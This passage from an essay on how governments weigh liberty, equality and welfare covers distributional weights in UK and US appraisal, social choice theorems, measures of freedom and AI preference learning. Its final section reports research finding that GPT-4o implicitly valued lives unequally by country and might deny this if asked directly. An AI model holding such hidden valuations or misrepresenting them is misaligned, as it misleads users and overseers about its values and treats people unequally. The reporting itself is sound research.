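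British officials can do this calculation before a decision rather than after. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guide to appraising policies, suggests working out how much an unpriced benefit would have to be worth for a proposal's benefits to exceed its costs. Analysts then explain whether it is likely to be worth that much. Suppose a park would cost £10 million and bring £7 million of benefits that analysts can price. If a minister approves it on these grounds, we can infer that the minister values its other benefits at £3 million or more, but not exactly how much.

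Even the bound doesn't hold if the choice was arbitrary, as Sen's maximizing rule allows when two policies are unranked. If Parliament keeps the present law only because it has to choose something, its decision doesn't show that *w* is above 1.5.

We could look for such cases by offering small improvements. Suppose Parliament would keep the present law even if the ban came with pianos. Suppose also that if the ban were already in force, Parliament would keep it even if switching to the present law came with free music lessons. No fixed weighting of these effects would explain both decisions. But Parliament might find the policies impossible to rank, or it might just dislike change, and we couldn't tell which from its choices alone.

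### Prices from markets

Markets make the inference easier because many people make similar choices on slightly different terms. HM Treasury's guide recommends comparing house prices in areas with more and less green space to estimate what people will pay to live near a park. American economists similarly compare wages in safer and more dangerous jobs. If workers get $1,200 a year more for a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them together get an extra $12 million for one additional expected death. Some US agencies use about this figure to value each death a regulation prevents.

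Such rates describe what people do, but they may be poor guides to value. The workers may misjudge the risk, or have no better job to go to. There is also no market in school bans, so we can't observe thousands of parliaments accepting different losses in exchange for more equality.

### What a year of life has cost

Governments do make many decisions about safety. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States and calculated the cost of each per year of life saved. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life. The median was $19,000 for medical treatments, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins.

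The figures from Tengs and colleagues are weak evidence that Americans valued a year of life almost 150 times as much if the threat was a toxin. The researchers took their interventions from published economic analyses, and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling later objected that most of the environmental ones had never taken effect. If nobody adopted a measure, its cost doesn't show that anyone thought a year of life was worth that much. Controls on toxins may also prevent illness and damage to wildlife, which a cost per year of life leaves out.

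More recent official figures also vary. For about two decades NICE, which decides what treatments the National Health Service in England should offer, normally accepted new ones that cost up to £20,000 to £30,000 for each year of healthy life they added. The 2022 edition of the Treasury's guide valued a year of healthy life at £70,000. In the United States, valuing a life at $12 million works out at $300,000 a year for someone who would otherwise have lived another 40 years.

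These figures don't all measure the same thing. The Treasury's figure comes from surveys of what people would pay for better health, while NICE's threshold is closer to what the health service could have bought with the money instead. Still, a government that pays £70,000 for a year of healthy life in one programme and turns one down at £35,000 in another could save more years for the same money. This holds whatever a year of healthy life is worth, as long as it is worth the same in both programmes.

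### Counting a poor person's pound for more

What people will pay depends on how much money they have. A rich family may offer more than a poor one for the same park simply because each pound matters less to it. Some governments correct for this with distributional weights, which count a pound for more if it goes to someone poorer. The usual formula is:

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^ε

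Here ε is the elasticity of marginal utility, the number that also determined the cost of inequality in Atkinson's index. The weights depend heavily on it:

| Income | ε = 1 | ε = 1.3 | ε = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the median | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| The median | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Twice the median | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Ten times the median | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Suppose a policy takes £100 from a household on twice the median income and gives it to one on half the median. If ε is 1.3, the loss counts as £41 and the gain as £246. The policy would pass even if only £17 reached the poorer household.

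In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the US president's office, added this formula to Circular A-4, its instructions to federal agencies on analysing regulations. OMB set ε at 1.4. It said it had considered six kinds of evidence, but it did not show how it got from them to 1.4.

All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis opposed the weights when OMB proposed them. The nine official reviewers of the draft also mostly thought its approach to distribution was ill-advised, according to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, written by one of the nine. OMB still kept the weighting, as Xie notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

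One objection is that weights can make agencies redistribute wastefully. Suppose the median household earns $75,000 and a family on $25,000 owns a house worth $25,000. The weight on the family's losses would be about 4.7, so an agency could justify spending $100,000 of median households' money to save the house from a flood. If the government gave the family $50,000 in cash instead, both the family and the taxpayers would be better off. This is a good argument for giving cash when possible, but an agency that writes flood rules usually has no way to do so.

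OMB made an exception for risks of death. If agencies had applied the formula to the usual $12 million per life, they would have valued a life at about $56 million in a household with an income of $25,000 and $320,000 in a household with an income of $1 million. OMB avoided this by assuming that the amount people will pay for safety rises with income exactly as fast as the value of a dollar falls. If so, weighting the amount each person will pay would give the same figure for everyone, and a uniform $12 million already includes the weights. Critics replied that the evidence doesn't support this assumption.

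### The American weights disappear

In an executive order in the Federal Register (2025), President Trump told OMB to revoke the circular and bring back the September 2003 version, which OMB did on 12 February 2025. In April, OMB's director, Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, also replaced a companion circular, which contained the same weights, with its 1992 version. OMB's list of memoranda shows no further change to Circular A-4 up to late June 2026. Under the 2003 version, agencies are asked to describe who gains and who loses, but are given no weights.

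The same order requires agencies to identify ten regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to keep the total cost of new rules in 2025 well below zero. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* concludes that agencies are now effectively comparing costs with cost savings instead of weighing benefits against costs. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) made a similar complaint about Trump's first term, when agencies had to eliminate two regulations for each new one, regardless of the benefits.

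Leaving out distributional weights still gives every dollar a weight of 1, which is what the formula gives if ε is 0. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth argues that using weights, rather than leaving them out, counts everyone's welfare equally. This is true if everyone gets the same welfare from the same income, but Sen's example of a person with a disability shows why they may not.

Many economists defend unweighted analysis by saying that governments should redistribute through taxes and benefits and let regulators concentrate on total gains. But American analysts also ignore redistribution when they analyse taxes. Leiserson, in *Reforming regulation*, explains that standard cost-benefit analysis counts a tax payment as zero net cost, because the government gains what the taxpayer loses. In 2024 the US Treasury announced measures against a form of tax avoidance by large partnerships,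 and expected them to raise more than $100 billion over ten years. When the Trump administration moved to reverse one of them, its analysis counted $163 million in lower compliance costs and no lost revenue. In October 2026 Leiserson proposed that the White House stop requiring cost-benefit analysis of such rules.

### Two values of ε in one Treasury

The United Kingdom still uses distributional weights. HM Treasury's 2026 guide uses the same formula with ε at 1.3, a value taken from a review of international evidence. Analysts who apply the weights must show the unweighted results beside the weighted ones. The housing ministry, MHCLG, also says they should tell decision makers what judgement they made about the size of the weights.

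HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses the same elasticity, ε, to compare people now with people in the future, who will probably be richer. It cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 but assumes 1.0. If ε only measures how fast marginal utility falls, the Treasury should use one number for both purposes. If ε also reflects the Treasury's aversion to inequality, the two numbers might differ for a good reason, but then neither is just an estimate of how people's welfare depends on income.

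It can also be hard to tell whose income to use. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers how benefits in one market pass to others. If a faster train service raises rents in a poor town, for instance, some of the benefit may go to landlords who live elsewhere.

### Reading weights from taxes

Governments do much of their redistribution through taxes, so tax rates may be better evidence of their weights. Economists can assume that a government chose its rates to maximize a weighted total of people's gains and losses, and then calculate which weights would make those rates optimal. They call these inverse-optimum weights.

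Suppose a country taxes income above £100,000 at 50%, and people above that line earn £200,000 on average. The government considers raising the rate to 51%:

1. If nobody changed their behaviour, each of these people would pay £1,000 more on average.
2. They would now keep 49p of each extra pound instead of 50p, which is 2% less. Suppose their reported income falls by 0.2% for each 1% fall in what they keep. It then falls by 0.4%, or £800.
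3. The government loses about half of that £800 in tax, so it gains about £600 instead of £1,000.

If the government thinks 50% is exactly right, it must value £1,000 held by top earners the same as £600 of public money. The weight on a top earner's pound is therefore 0.6.

The inferred weight depends on how strongly top earners respond to taxes. If their income falls by 0.4% instead of 0.2%, the weight is 0.2. If it falls by 0.6%, the weight is −0.2, which would mean the government is willing to lose money to make top earners poorer. More likely, the government misjudged how they would respond.

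In a 2020 paper, the economist Nathaniel Hendren applied the method to American tax returns and found that the tax system implied a dollar for the poor counted for roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much as a dollar for the rich. OMB's 2023 formula would have counted a dollar for a household on $25,000 about 48 times as much as a dollar for one on $400,000. The weights inferred from the US government's taxes are therefore very different from those inferred from its instructions to regulators.

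Inverse-optimum weights may also reflect political power. Bas Jacobs, Egbert Jongen and Floris Zoutman calculated these weights in 2017 from the detailed election proposals of Dutch political parties. Every party gave more weight to people on middle incomes than to the poor, and almost none to the rich. It's hard to think of a moral theory that would recommend this, but middle-income voters are numerous and parties want their votes.

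Even if we could infer a government's weights perfectly, they might be wrong. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament granted slave owners £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. An economist could calculate the weights implied by that decision, but nobody should use them to make later decisions.

### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi tried to derive the form of a weighting from principles instead of behaviour. In 1955 he proved a theorem about gambles. It has three conditions:

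- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- Society's preferences satisfy them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society.

It follows that social value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. With two people:

social value = (*a* × Ann's utility) + (*b* × Bob's utility) + a constant

If society also prefers any gamble that is better for someone and worse for nobody, both weights can be positive. The proof goes roughly like this:

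1. If two gambles give Ann the same expected utility and also give Bob the same expected utility, both people are indifferent between them. By the third condition society is too. So social value depends only on the two expected utilities.
2. Now toss a fair coin to choose between gambles X and Y. Ann's expected utility is halfway between her utilities for X and for Y, and so is Bob's. Since society also follows expected utility theory, social value is halfway as well.
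3. The same holds for any other odds. Only a weighted sum, with or without a constant added, always behaves in this way.

The conditions leave no room for valuing equality of outcomes in itself. Suppose society tosses a fair coin under one of two arrangements:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First arrangement | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| Second arrangement | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |

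Ann and Bob each have an even chance of getting 1 under either arrangement, so both are indifferent, and the third condition requires society to be indifferent too. But they always end up equal under the first arrangement and never do under the second. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer the first, and so will reject the third condition. Someone who values liberty apart from its effects on welfare can reject it for a similar reason. The second condition also assumes that society's preferences are complete, so we can't use the theorem to show that every pair of policies can be ranked.

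The theorem also doesn't supply the weights. Weights are meaningful only relative to units, as with liberty and equality, and expected utility theory doesn't fix the units of anyone's utility. Giving Ann and Bob equal weights therefore means nothing until someone specifies how a unit of his utility compares with a unit of hers.

In another argument for equal weights, Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who has the same chance of being anyone in society, with that person's tastes and income. The observer should prefer the policy with the highest average utility. But she has to compare being Ann under one policy with being Bob under another, so she needs a common scale first.

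### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps society could avoid such comparisons by using only people's rankings, as an election does. Suppose three voters rank three school policies:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Tax | Vouchers | Ban |
| Bob | Vouchers | Ban | Tax |
| Cara | Ban | Tax | Vouchers |

Two of the three prefer the tax to vouchers, two prefer vouchers to a ban, and two prefer a ban to the tax. Each option therefore loses a majority vote to one of the others.

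Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every other rule has a serious defect too. If there are at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a social ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles, whatever rankings people have.
- It respects unanimous preferences.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
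- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences always become society's.

Giving points for each place in a voter's ranking, for example, breaks the third condition. Suppose first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. Three voters rank the tax first, a ban second and vouchers third. Two other voters rank the ban first, vouchers second and the tax third. The ban beats the tax by 7 points to 6. If those two voters move vouchers to last place, the tax beats the ban by 8 points to 7, although no voter has changed how they rank the tax against the ban.

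Arrow's theorem also applies if we replace the voters with values. Suppose we rank policies separately by liberty, equality and welfare, without knowing how large the differences are. If the rankings can take any form, a rule for combining them that meets Arrow's other conditions must make one value a dictator. Whenever one policy ranks above another on that value, the rule must rank it higher overall, however much worse it does on the other values. This is very close to the lexical priority that Rawls gave to basic liberties. To avoid a dictator without giving up another of Arrow's conditions, we have to compare a loss of liberty with a gain in equality or welfare, which requires some kind of weighting.

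### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Sen argued in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that Arrow's framework leaves out too much information. It uses how each person ranks the options but not how much anyone gains or loses, or who is worse off. Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when each person's utility is measured on a separate scale, and disappears only if we can compare utility between people.

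Suppose the tax gives Ann a welfare of 9 and Bob 4, while a ban gives Ann 6 and Bob 5. If we can compare people's gains and losses, we can add them up. Ann would lose 3 from the ban and Bob would gain 1, so the tax has the higher total. If we can compare only how well off people are, we can still choose the policy that is best for the worst-off person. That policy is the ban, because Bob is worse off than Ann under both policies and does better with the ban.

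Both rules avoid Arrow's result, but someone has to choose between them and decide how Ann's scale lines up with Bob's. The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation can test whether one person gets more satisfaction than another, so economists who make such comparisons are adding a value judgement. This seems too strong for everyday cases, since we have good evidence that someone in agony is worse off than someone with a mild headache. Robbins is more persuasive about the precise rates that a weighted sum requires, because people who agree on all the evidence about Ann and Bob could still disagree about whether a point of her welfare is worth 1.1 or 1.2 points of his.

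Sen thought rough comparisons are often enough. His example was Nero burning Rome. We can be confident that the other Romans lost more than Nero gained, even if we don't know exactly how to convert his pleasure into their suffering.

Suppose a policy raises Ann's welfare by 10 units on her scale and lowers Bob's by 4 on his, and that one of Bob's units is worth between half and twice one of Ann's. Bob's loss is then worth between 2 and 8 of Ann's units, so the policy raises total welfare at every exchange rate in that range. If Bob lost 6 units instead, his loss would be worth between 3 and 12 of Ann's units, which could be more or less than her gain, so the policy could not be ranked.

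## What can be calculated when no weighting is agreed?

A government that has not agreed how to weigh liberty against equality can still check a range of exchange rates between them, as with Ann's and Bob's welfare, but it first needs a score for each value. Happiness surveys and Atkinson's index of inequality rest on disputed assumptions, and liberty is at least as hard to measure.

### Can liberty be measured?

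The simplest method is to count a person's options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible axioms lead to it:

- **No choice:** Any two sets that contain only one option offer the same freedom.
- **More choice:** Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- **Independence:** Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

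Suppose Ann can choose between schools A and B, and Bob can choose between C and D. The axioms imply that they are equally free:

1. A alone offers the same freedom as C alone. Add B to both, and {A, B} offers the same freedom as {B, C}.
2. B alone offers the same freedom as D alone. Add C to both, and {B, C} offers the same freedom as {C, D}.
3. So {A, B} offers the same freedom as {C, D}.

This argument extends to sets of any size, so only the number of options matters. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, object that ten ways of walking to work may offer less freedom than one way of walking and one of cycling. The independence axiom seems to be at fault. A mother who can choose only a Charedi school has no more choice than one who can choose only the local comprehensive. If we also offer both of them another comprehensive nearly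 identical to the local one, the first mother seems to gain more freedom, but the axiom rules this out.

*Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote 2021) reports that Pattanaik and Xu themselves found the result absurd and later rejected some of their axioms. The rejected axioms are hard to replace, because Martin van Hees has proved that several natural ways of making diversity count are inconsistent.

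The political philosopher Ian Carter thinks we can measure a person's overall freedom without judging how valuable the options are. Carter (1999), in *A Measure of Freedom*, starts from a formula of Hillel Steiner's:

freedom = actions nobody prevents / (actions nobody prevents + actions somebody prevents)

To measure freedom by counting the actions open to a person, we have to know what counts as one action. A driver who puts her arm out of the window to signal a turn could be doing one thing or three. Carter counts physical movements, dividing space and time into small units so that the number of movements is finite. He gives a movement more weight if its foreseeable effects take up more space and time. If Ann could start an avalanche by clapping and Bob could not, being able to clap would add more to her freedom than to his. In practice, Carter would use rougher indicators, such as the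 market value of people's possessions and skills.

Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka deny that overall freedom matters. They think we should care about particular freedoms, such as freedom of speech. Carter answers that a released prisoner can be glad of his freedom without having a particular use for it in mind, and that people don't know what they will want later. In an interview with Costella (2021), in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, he adds that a measure that gives valuable options more weight is measuring the values behind those weights instead of freedom.

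A physical measure might show that Charedi families would lose very little freedom under a ban on private schools, since their children would still travel to a building and sit in a classroom. Carter could reply that a small loss of freedom can be serious in other ways, because he thinks particular freedoms also have their own value. But a government would then have to decide how much each kind of loss should affect its liberty score. The economist Robert Sugden has objected that there is no neutral way to measure action. Carter replies that we can have ethical reasons for choosing a physical measure, as long as the measure does not rate the actions. That seems right, but people with different ethical views may then choose different measures.

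We can sometimes compare freedom without assigning it a number. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, study rules for assigning things such as school places. A child's menu is the set of schools she could get by changing her stated preferences while everyone else's stay the same. One rule gives her at least as much freedom as another if her menu under the first always includes every school on her menu under the second.

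Basteck and Lojkine consider school-assignment rules under which nobody can gain by lying, and assume that any school could be a child's favourite. They prove that one such rule gives every child at least as much freedom as another, and some child more, exactly when it leaves every child at least as well off and sometimes leaves someone better off. This is because each child gets the best school on her menu, so adding a school can't make her worse off, and makes her better off if that school is her favourite.

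Liberty and welfare can sometimes increase together, and then no weighting is needed. But suppose children choose schools in turn, and there are only as many places as children. The first child can choose any school, while the last must take the only place left. No other rule would give every child more freedom, because the first child already has every option. Comparing the children's options therefore can't settle whether the order is fair.

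### Four school policies

Suppose officials have settled on measures and scored four school policies from 0 to 10 on each value (the figures are hypothetical):

| Policy | Liberty | Equality | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Q | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| S | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The government can eliminate S without any weighting. R is better than S for liberty and equality and just as good for welfare, so R dominates S. None of the three remaining policies dominates another, so all three are Pareto-efficient.

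Choosing among them requires a further rule. Here are the winners under four rules, first with the original scores and then with every equality score doubled:

| Rule | Original scores | Equality doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | P and Q tie on 17 | Q, with 24 |
| Multiply the scores | Q, with 168 | Q, with 336 |
| Pick the best lowest score | R, with 5 | P, with 6 |
| Put liberty first | P | P |

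Doubling the equality scores only changes their units, but it turns the tie between P and Q into a win for Q, just as giving equality a weight of 2 on the old scale would. Someone who adds up the scores with "equal weights" has therefore chosen a weighting by choosing the units.

Multiplication avoids this problem, because doubling one scale doubles every product. But the result depends on where each scale starts. If we subtract 2 from every liberty score, P gets 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 and Q gets 2 × 7 × 6 = 84, so P now wins. Neither change affects the ranking under lexical priority for liberty, but that rule ignores how much equality P gives up.

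Calculation can still narrow the dispute. Write *a*, *b* and *c* for the weights on liberty, equality and welfare. With the original scores, the difference between P and Q is:

(8*a* + 3*b* + 6*c*) − (4*a* + 7*b* + 6*c*) = 4*a* − 4*b*

The weight on welfare has cancelled out, so a government that accepts weighted sums only has to decide whether a point of liberty is worth more than a point of equality. Everyone who thinks it is will choose P, whether they think it is worth slightly more or ten times as much.

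R cannot win under any weighted sum. The average of P's and Q's scores is 6 for liberty, 5 for equality and 6 for welfare, which is at least as good as R on every value, so P or Q scores at least as high as R whatever the weights. R can't tie for first place either, because a tie would require zero weight on liberty and welfare, and Q beats R if only equality counts. A government that searched for policies by trying every weighting would never find R, although R is efficient and has the highest minimum score.

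### Is it safe to eliminate S?

Some philosophers doubt that a dominant option is always better. Chang argues that improving a thing in one respect can upset its balance. A murder-mystery epilogue might add literary merit to *Pride and Prejudice* but leave it a worse novel. Similarly, someone might say that P is worse than S because P does so much more for liberty than for equality.

Hedden and Muñoz (2023), in *Dimensions of value*, reply that if balance matters, we should give it its own score. Suppose a policy's balance score is minus the gap between its liberty and equality scores. P gets −5, Q gets −3, and R and S both get 0. P no longer dominates S, because S is better balanced. But R still dominates S, so the government can eliminate S.

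Hedden and Muñoz treat the idea of having "too much" of a good thing in the same way. If a soldier can be too willing to take risks, then he is better the closer he is to the ideal willingness, and we should score that closeness instead. Constantinescu suggests that some improvements are too small to count, such as adding two mildly insightful lines to a novel. Hedden and Muñoz answer that if the lines make the novel more insightful and no worse in any other way, they make it better, though only barely.

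These replies are convincing, but they make dominance less useful in practice. Whenever a dominant option seems worse, Hedden and Muñoz can say that the list of values left something out or described a value badly. So officials can safely eliminate S only if their three scores cover everything that matters. If S were the only policy that kept village schools open, the officials might need a fourth score.

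Officials also have to check that the better option is at least as good on every other value. It isn't enough that it is not worse. Hedden and Muñoz adapt an example from Caspar Hare, in which three people could each be a professor or a journalist, and neither life is better or equally good. A plus sign marks a slightly better version of the same life:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
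| Ann | Journalist | Professor+ | Professor |
| Bob | Professor | Journalist | Professor+ |
| Cara | Professor+ | Professor | Journalist |

A is better than B for Cara and not worse for the others, whose lives in A and B are unranked. Likewise, B is better than C for Ann, C is better than A for Bob, and neither is worse for anyone else. A program that ignored unranked values would therefore rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. The stricter test leaves all three outcomes unranked.

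### Rankings with gaps

Sen thought we shouldn't invent a complete ranking when our reasons support only part of one. As with Rabinowicz's permissible rankings, we can keep only the comparisons that every reasonable ranking shares. The four rules above all rank P, Q and R at least as high as S. They conflict on every other pair, so the result is a partial ranking with S at the bottom.

Fayard and colleagues apply a similar test to what Sen calls capabilities, the kinds of life really open to a person. Ann's set of possible lives dominates Bob's if, for every life he could lead, she could lead one at least as good in every respect. If Ann could have better health than Bob but he could travel more widely, it may be that neither set dominates the other.

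Economists can represent a partial ranking with several utility functions instead of one. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to Robert Aumann, who in 1962 dropped the requirement that rational preferences be complete. Aumann showed that a single function can still give a higher number to whichever option someone prefers. But the function also gives numbers to options she can't rank, so we can't use it to identify those options. If we know only that P scores 17 and R scores 15, we can't tell whether she prefers P or can't rank the two.

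A set of utility functions can represent preferences that leave some options unranked. Efe Ok proved a result of this kind in 2002 for choices without risk, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok proved one for gambles in 2004. If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory other than completeness, including a suitable continuity condition, there is a set of utility functions that represents them. One gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. The continuity condition excludes lexical priority.

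The liberty and equality scores are two functions that together reproduce the whole partial ranking of the four school policies, even though there are three values. P, Q and R are each at least as good as S on both scores, and better on at least one. In every other pair, one policy is better for liberty and the other for equality. But the theorem doesn't determine which functions belong in the set. Someone who thinks liberty matters only as a means to welfare would leave out the liberty score.

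It also doesn't settle which options a government may choose. Suppose the government accepts every weighted sum as reasonable. Sen's maximizing rule lets it choose R, because no single policy beats R under every weighting. R beats P if only equality counts, and beats Q if only liberty counts. The American philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule that allows only options that are best under at least one acceptable weighting, which excludes R. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) also discusses Levi's rule.

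A supporter of Levi's rule could point out that tossing a coin between P and Q gives better average scores than R for liberty and welfare, and the same average score for equality. But the country would get either P or Q, not their average. Someone who wants a tolerable level of every value therefore has a good reason to prefer R, and a reason to doubt that weighted sums are the only acceptable way to combine values.

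### Looking for a better option

The government could look for a better option instead of choosing among P, Q and R. London and Mohseni imagine an arborist and a baker who both want a rare orange. If they think only about how much of it each will get, one person's gain is the other's loss. Once they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, both can have what they want.

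London and Mohseni call this "value refinement", though much of it consists in describing options more precisely. Suppose Q is a ban on private schools whose details are still open. The officials' scores for Q are an average of two equally likely versions:

| | Liberty | Equality | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban that exempts cheap religious schools | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Ban that also forbids home schooling | 0 | 7 | 5 |
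| Q, before anyone specified the details | 4 | 7 | 6 |

The first version dominates every other policy, so the government can choose it without deciding how much liberty is worth. The average score for each value is the same as before, but the government gains because it can now choose the better version.

London and Mohseni's theorem concerns a choice between two options, each better on one of two values. The agent splits one option into two more specific versions without knowing how they will score. London and Mohseni assume that, on average, she expects the versions to be as good as the original on each value, and that her beliefs allow for a range of results in which one version dominates everything else. They prove that she then has a positive probability of finding such a version.

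The theorem's conclusion follows almost entirely from the second assumption, which already gives a dominant version some chance of turning up. London and Mohseni call this assumption mild because it fails only if the agent is certain that no such version exists, but the chance could be one in a million. If the two versions of the ban had scored 5 and 3 for liberty, with the other scores unchanged, neither would have dominated P. The theorem is a good reason to think about an option's details before sacrificing one value for another, but not to expect the conflict to disappear.

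Looking for better versions also takes time. London and Mohseni show that someone who measures everything on a single utility scale should keep refining until the expected gain from another round is smaller than the loss from carrying it out, provided that each round brings a smaller gain than the last. A government without an agreed weighting can't always apply this rule. If another month of drafting would probably add a little liberty but delay a gain in equality, deciding whether to continue again requires weighing liberty against equality.

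### When the calculation is too hard

Once the government chooses a weighting, a computer can rank the four policies instantly. Other welfare problems have a definite answer that is hard to find.

Suppose a government has five grants to share between two schools and cannot split a grant. The grants would add 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 units of welfare whichever school got them, so the total is 30 however they are shared. If the government wants to do as much as possible for the worse-off school, the best answer is 15 each, with one school getting the grants worth 8 and 7 and the other getting the rest. A natural shortcut is to start with the largest grant and give each one to the school that has less so far, but this leaves the schools with 17 and 13.

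With five grants, a computer can check all 32 ways of sharing them. With a hundred, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways, which is too many to check. Faster methods work if the gains are small whole numbers, but no known method is fast in every case. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

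Two utility functions were enough to represent the partial ranking of P, Q, R and S. Drago and colleagues note that finding the smallest number of utility functions that will represent a given partial ranking is also NP-hard.

Even a list of efficient options can be too long to use. Suppose each clause of the hundred-clause bill adds some liberty, takes away the same amount of equality and leaves welfare unchanged. Then no version dominates any other, and all 2¹⁰⁰ versions are efficient. If the government agreed that a point of liberty was worth more than a point of equality, it could easily find the best version, which keeps every clause. An agreed weighting would not help with the grants, where everyone already agrees on the goal and the only problem is finding the best way to reach it.

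## What do present AI systems do when these values conflict?

### Training data without a "neither"

Developers often teach AI systems what people value by showing raters two options, such as two answers to the same request, and asking which is better. They usually turn the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater picks X over Y depends only on the difference between their scores:

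chance of picking X = 1 / (1 + e^(Y's score − X's score))

If X scores 2 points more than the alternative, the chance that a rater prefers X is 88%. If the scores are the same, it is 50%. If raters have to choose between a school ban and the present law, can't rank them, and split evenly, the model will give both policies the same score, as if they were equally good. Drago and colleagues point out that when raters decline to choose, developers commonly discard the comparison.

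*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a rater who has several priorities, each with a weight. Her weighted reasons for each option are added up separately. If both totals are low, she is indifferent. If both are high and close together, she is conflicted. Suppose equality and liberty each have a weight of 0.5, equality favours the ban by 0.8 and liberty favours the present law by 0.7. The totals are 0.40 and 0.35, so she is conflicted. If equality and liberty favoured those options by only 0.08 and 0.07, the totals would be 0.040 and 0.035, and she would be indifferent. If she has to choose one option, her answer doesn't show whether she is conflicted or indifferent.

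Flanigan and Si then simulated people who had to choose even when they were undecided. Some tossed a coin, some followed their most important priority, and some favoured whichever candidate was most like themselves. A program that treated all their answers as real preferences got their weights wrong by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Its decisions were usually still good and lost, on average, 0.5% to 2.6% of the value at stake. But in the worst cases it lost 17% to 39%, so forced answers may do little harm in routine decisions but a lot in rare ones.

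Letting people report indecision helped the program learn. With a moderate amount of indecision, its error after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale with a maximum of 2. The error was 0.34 when the program discarded undecided answers, and 0.16 even when people resolved their indecision in a way that matched the program's assumptions exactly. This makes sense because "X is better" limits the weights from only one side, while "I can't decide" shows that the reasons nearly balance. However, the simulated people reported their indecision honestly, and real raters might click "undecided" to save effort.

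Some priorities don't show up in the data even if nobody is undecided. Suppose two scholarships must each go to Ann or Bob, and the rater cares mostly about equality but slightly favours Ann, her niece. When she is asked about one scholarship alone, equality is a reason to pick Ann if Bob gets the other, and an equal reason to pick Bob if Ann gets it. These reasons cancel out, so she picks Ann. The program learns only that she favours her niece, and gives Ann both scholarships. If the rater's weights are 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on family, this scores 0.1, while one scholarship each would score 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such one-at-a-time questions can reveal the weight of a priority whose reasons always cancel in this way.

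Drago and colleagues propose a training method in which raters compare two options using four labels: better, worse, equal and incomparable. The program learns several scores for each option instead of one. The more the scores conflict in how they rank the two options, the higher the probability it assigns to "incomparable".

This makes training harder. If one policy is far better for liberty and far worse for welfare than another, the program should give "incomparable" a high probability whichever policy comes first. Halfway between these two orderings is a pair with no difference on either value, where "equal" should be more likely. The program's error for the label "incomparable" is therefore low at both ends and high in the middle. Drago and colleagues prove that every model with these properties has this problem, so a program that improves its scores step by step can get stuck on a poor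 solution.

The labels also don't fully identify the values. With two values, the program can recover the scores, but not which value is which or how strongly the two values conflict. With three, such as liberty, equality and welfare, infinitely many sets of scores fit the labels equally well, and only their total stays the same. The program would need more information, such as labels that rate the options on each value separately.

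### Exchange rates between lives

Developers rarely tell a language model how much liberty is worth in units of welfare, but researchers can try to infer such rates from its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible states of the world and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them, answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders and fitted a utility to every state. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the triples of states tested.

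To compare lives in different countries, they fitted a curve for each country:

utility of *N* lives = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

Suppose a model's utility for *N* lives in a country is *a* ln *N* + *b*. If *a* is 1 for both the United States and Japan, and *b* is 0 for the United States and 2.3 for Japan, then ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life, since ln 10 is about 2.3. Mazeika and colleagues found roughly this rate for GPT-4o. They noted that the model might deny valuing one country's people more than another's if asked directly.

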